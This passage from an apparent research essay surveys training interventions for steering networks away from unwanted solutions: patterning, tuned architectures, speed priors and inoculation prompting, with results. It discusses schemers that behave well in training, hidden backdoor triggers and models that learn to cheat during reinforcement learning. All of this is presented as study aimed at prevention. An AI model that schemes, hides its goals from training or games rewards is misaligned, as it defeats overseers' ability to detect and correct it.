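Patterning, Wang and Murfet's proposed method, works even with examples on which the rival solutions agree. Such examples can change how degenerate each solution is, and therefore its local learning coefficient, λ, even though they can't change which solution fits better. If the theory of Bayesian learning carries over to SGD, raising λ for the unwanted solution should make training less likely to select it.

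They tested this on transformers that learn whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. "(())" is correct and "))((" is not, although both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data leave out sequences like "))((", so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets.

Wang and Murfet measured each training sequence's *susceptibility* for both rules, meaning how much giving that sequence more weight would change λ. They call these values χ_nest(x) and χ_count(x). To favour nesting, the change in the weight of sequence x should be roughly proportional to

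χ_count(x) − χ_nest(x)

This simplification holds when the two sets of values are uncorrelated and equally large overall. If extra weight on a sequence raises λ by 3 for counting and by 1 for nesting, the sequence should get more weight.

Two kinds of sequence stood out. The first is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))", and adding more of these should favour counting. The second has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, such as ")()())", and adding more of these should favour nesting. The counting and nesting rules both reject all of these sequences.

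They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data. Mean accuracy on the left-out sequences, where only nesting gives the right answer, was 0.310 with the original data, 0.004 with more sequences of the first kind, and 0.497 with more of the second kind. All 100 models trained with more of the first kind learned to count. The method could therefore eliminate the nesting rule but not reliably produce it.

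The second change also worked differently than planned. Wang and Murfet meant it to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules, most of all for nesting. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. The new sequences might also have affected which rule the networks learned first, and we can't rule this out from the final accuracies.

The main drawback is that developers need trained examples of both solutions before they can steer between them. Wang and Murfet had 30 models covering the range from counting to nesting. For scheming, developers would need at least one model that schemes, and a model deliberately trained to scheme might have a different λ from one that started scheming in ordinary training.

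### Changing the network itself

Architecture can make one solution easier to reach without any change to the data. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained over 6,000 small language models, with 40 to 120 million parameters. As in their earlier work on small tasks, they tuned a transformer's activation curves on one kind of data and reused them in new models. The tuned curves improved learning on all seven datasets, although reusing them meant copying only 128 numbers into the new models.

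Curves tuned on text with its words and symbols in scrambled order worked very poorly, so the useful ones captured more than how often each symbol appears. The basins that training could reach also seemed wider. But the gains were specific to the kind of data. Curves tuned on mathematics made models worse at ordinary language and code, and most didn't transfer well from one type of maths question to another. A single model for all the questions gained 1.3 percentage points in accuracy, while models for individual question types gained 3.5 to 7.5.

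These experiments measured prediction and accuracy, not goals. The earlier copying experiment by Teney and colleagues is closer to choosing between rules. But they tuned the curves on longer sequences than they used to train the weights, so data that separated the better solution from the worse one still shaped the outcome, through the architecture instead of the weights.

Changing the optimiser or the loss can also change which solution training reaches. Mingard and colleagues showed this for the optimiser by comparing SGD variants, and Pezeshki and colleagues showed it for the loss by adding a penalty on large output scores. But neither result identifies a setting that favours honest goals over proxies.

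### Why a pure speed prior remains a proposal

A prior that penalises computation seems more ambitious, because it might disfavour schemers without anyone having to recognise one. Developers have not adopted it as a training method, partly because an ordinary network performs the same amount of computation whatever it has learned. They would have to penalise an estimate of the size of the circuit it actually uses, such as the number of active units. They also don't yet know how much weight to give speed relative to simplicity.

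High path dependence would also make it harder for a penalty that favors honest models to produce one. Suppose training adds a penalty of 0.01 for each active unit, and that a schemer uses 110 units while an equally good honest model uses 100. The honest model's penalty is lower by 0.1. But if turning the schemer into the honest model requires building 30 new units before removing 40 old ones, the penalty first rises by 0.3, and SGD will tend to leave the schemer as it is. Making the penalty ten times stronger doesn't help, because it raises this barrier to 3 while raising the benefit to 1. With low path dependence, training would find a way around the barrier, and the ranking of the finished models would matter more.

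Patterning is vulnerable to the same problem to the extent that its formula ranks finished solutions. Inoculation is less vulnerable because it changes what each training step strengthens. It also has to be in place while the model is learning the behaviour.

### Something has to tell the goals apart

Apart from a pure speed prior, these methods need information that separates the unwanted solution from the intended one.

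| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description that brings out the unwanted behaviour |
| Steering or concept ablation | An internal direction for the trait |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the examples |
| Patterning | Trained models of both solutions |
| Tuning the architecture | Data or a score that favours the intended solution |

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. However, a fairly loose description of it can be enough. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without knowing what the trigger was or which examples contained it. In another test, the "malicious, evil" instruction reduced misalignment caused by training on unpopular tastes in art and music, where no single example was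 harmful.

Scheming is harder to inoculate against because a schemer behaves well in training. Inoculation uses an instruction to explain something in the data that would otherwise push the model towards a bad trait. If a schemer's answers are exactly the ones an honest model would give, they contain no sign of scheming for an instruction to explain. An instruction could still help against cheating that might later lead to scheming, because the cheating appears in the data.

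Developers also need a reliable way to check that an intervention worked. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, as it stated the belief when asked directly, kept to it in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

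The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. Similar documents did steer later training as intended when they linked cheating to particular ethical views, an association the model didn't already have. In both cases the model appeared to have absorbed the belief, so its answers before reinforcement learning didn't show which set of documents would work.
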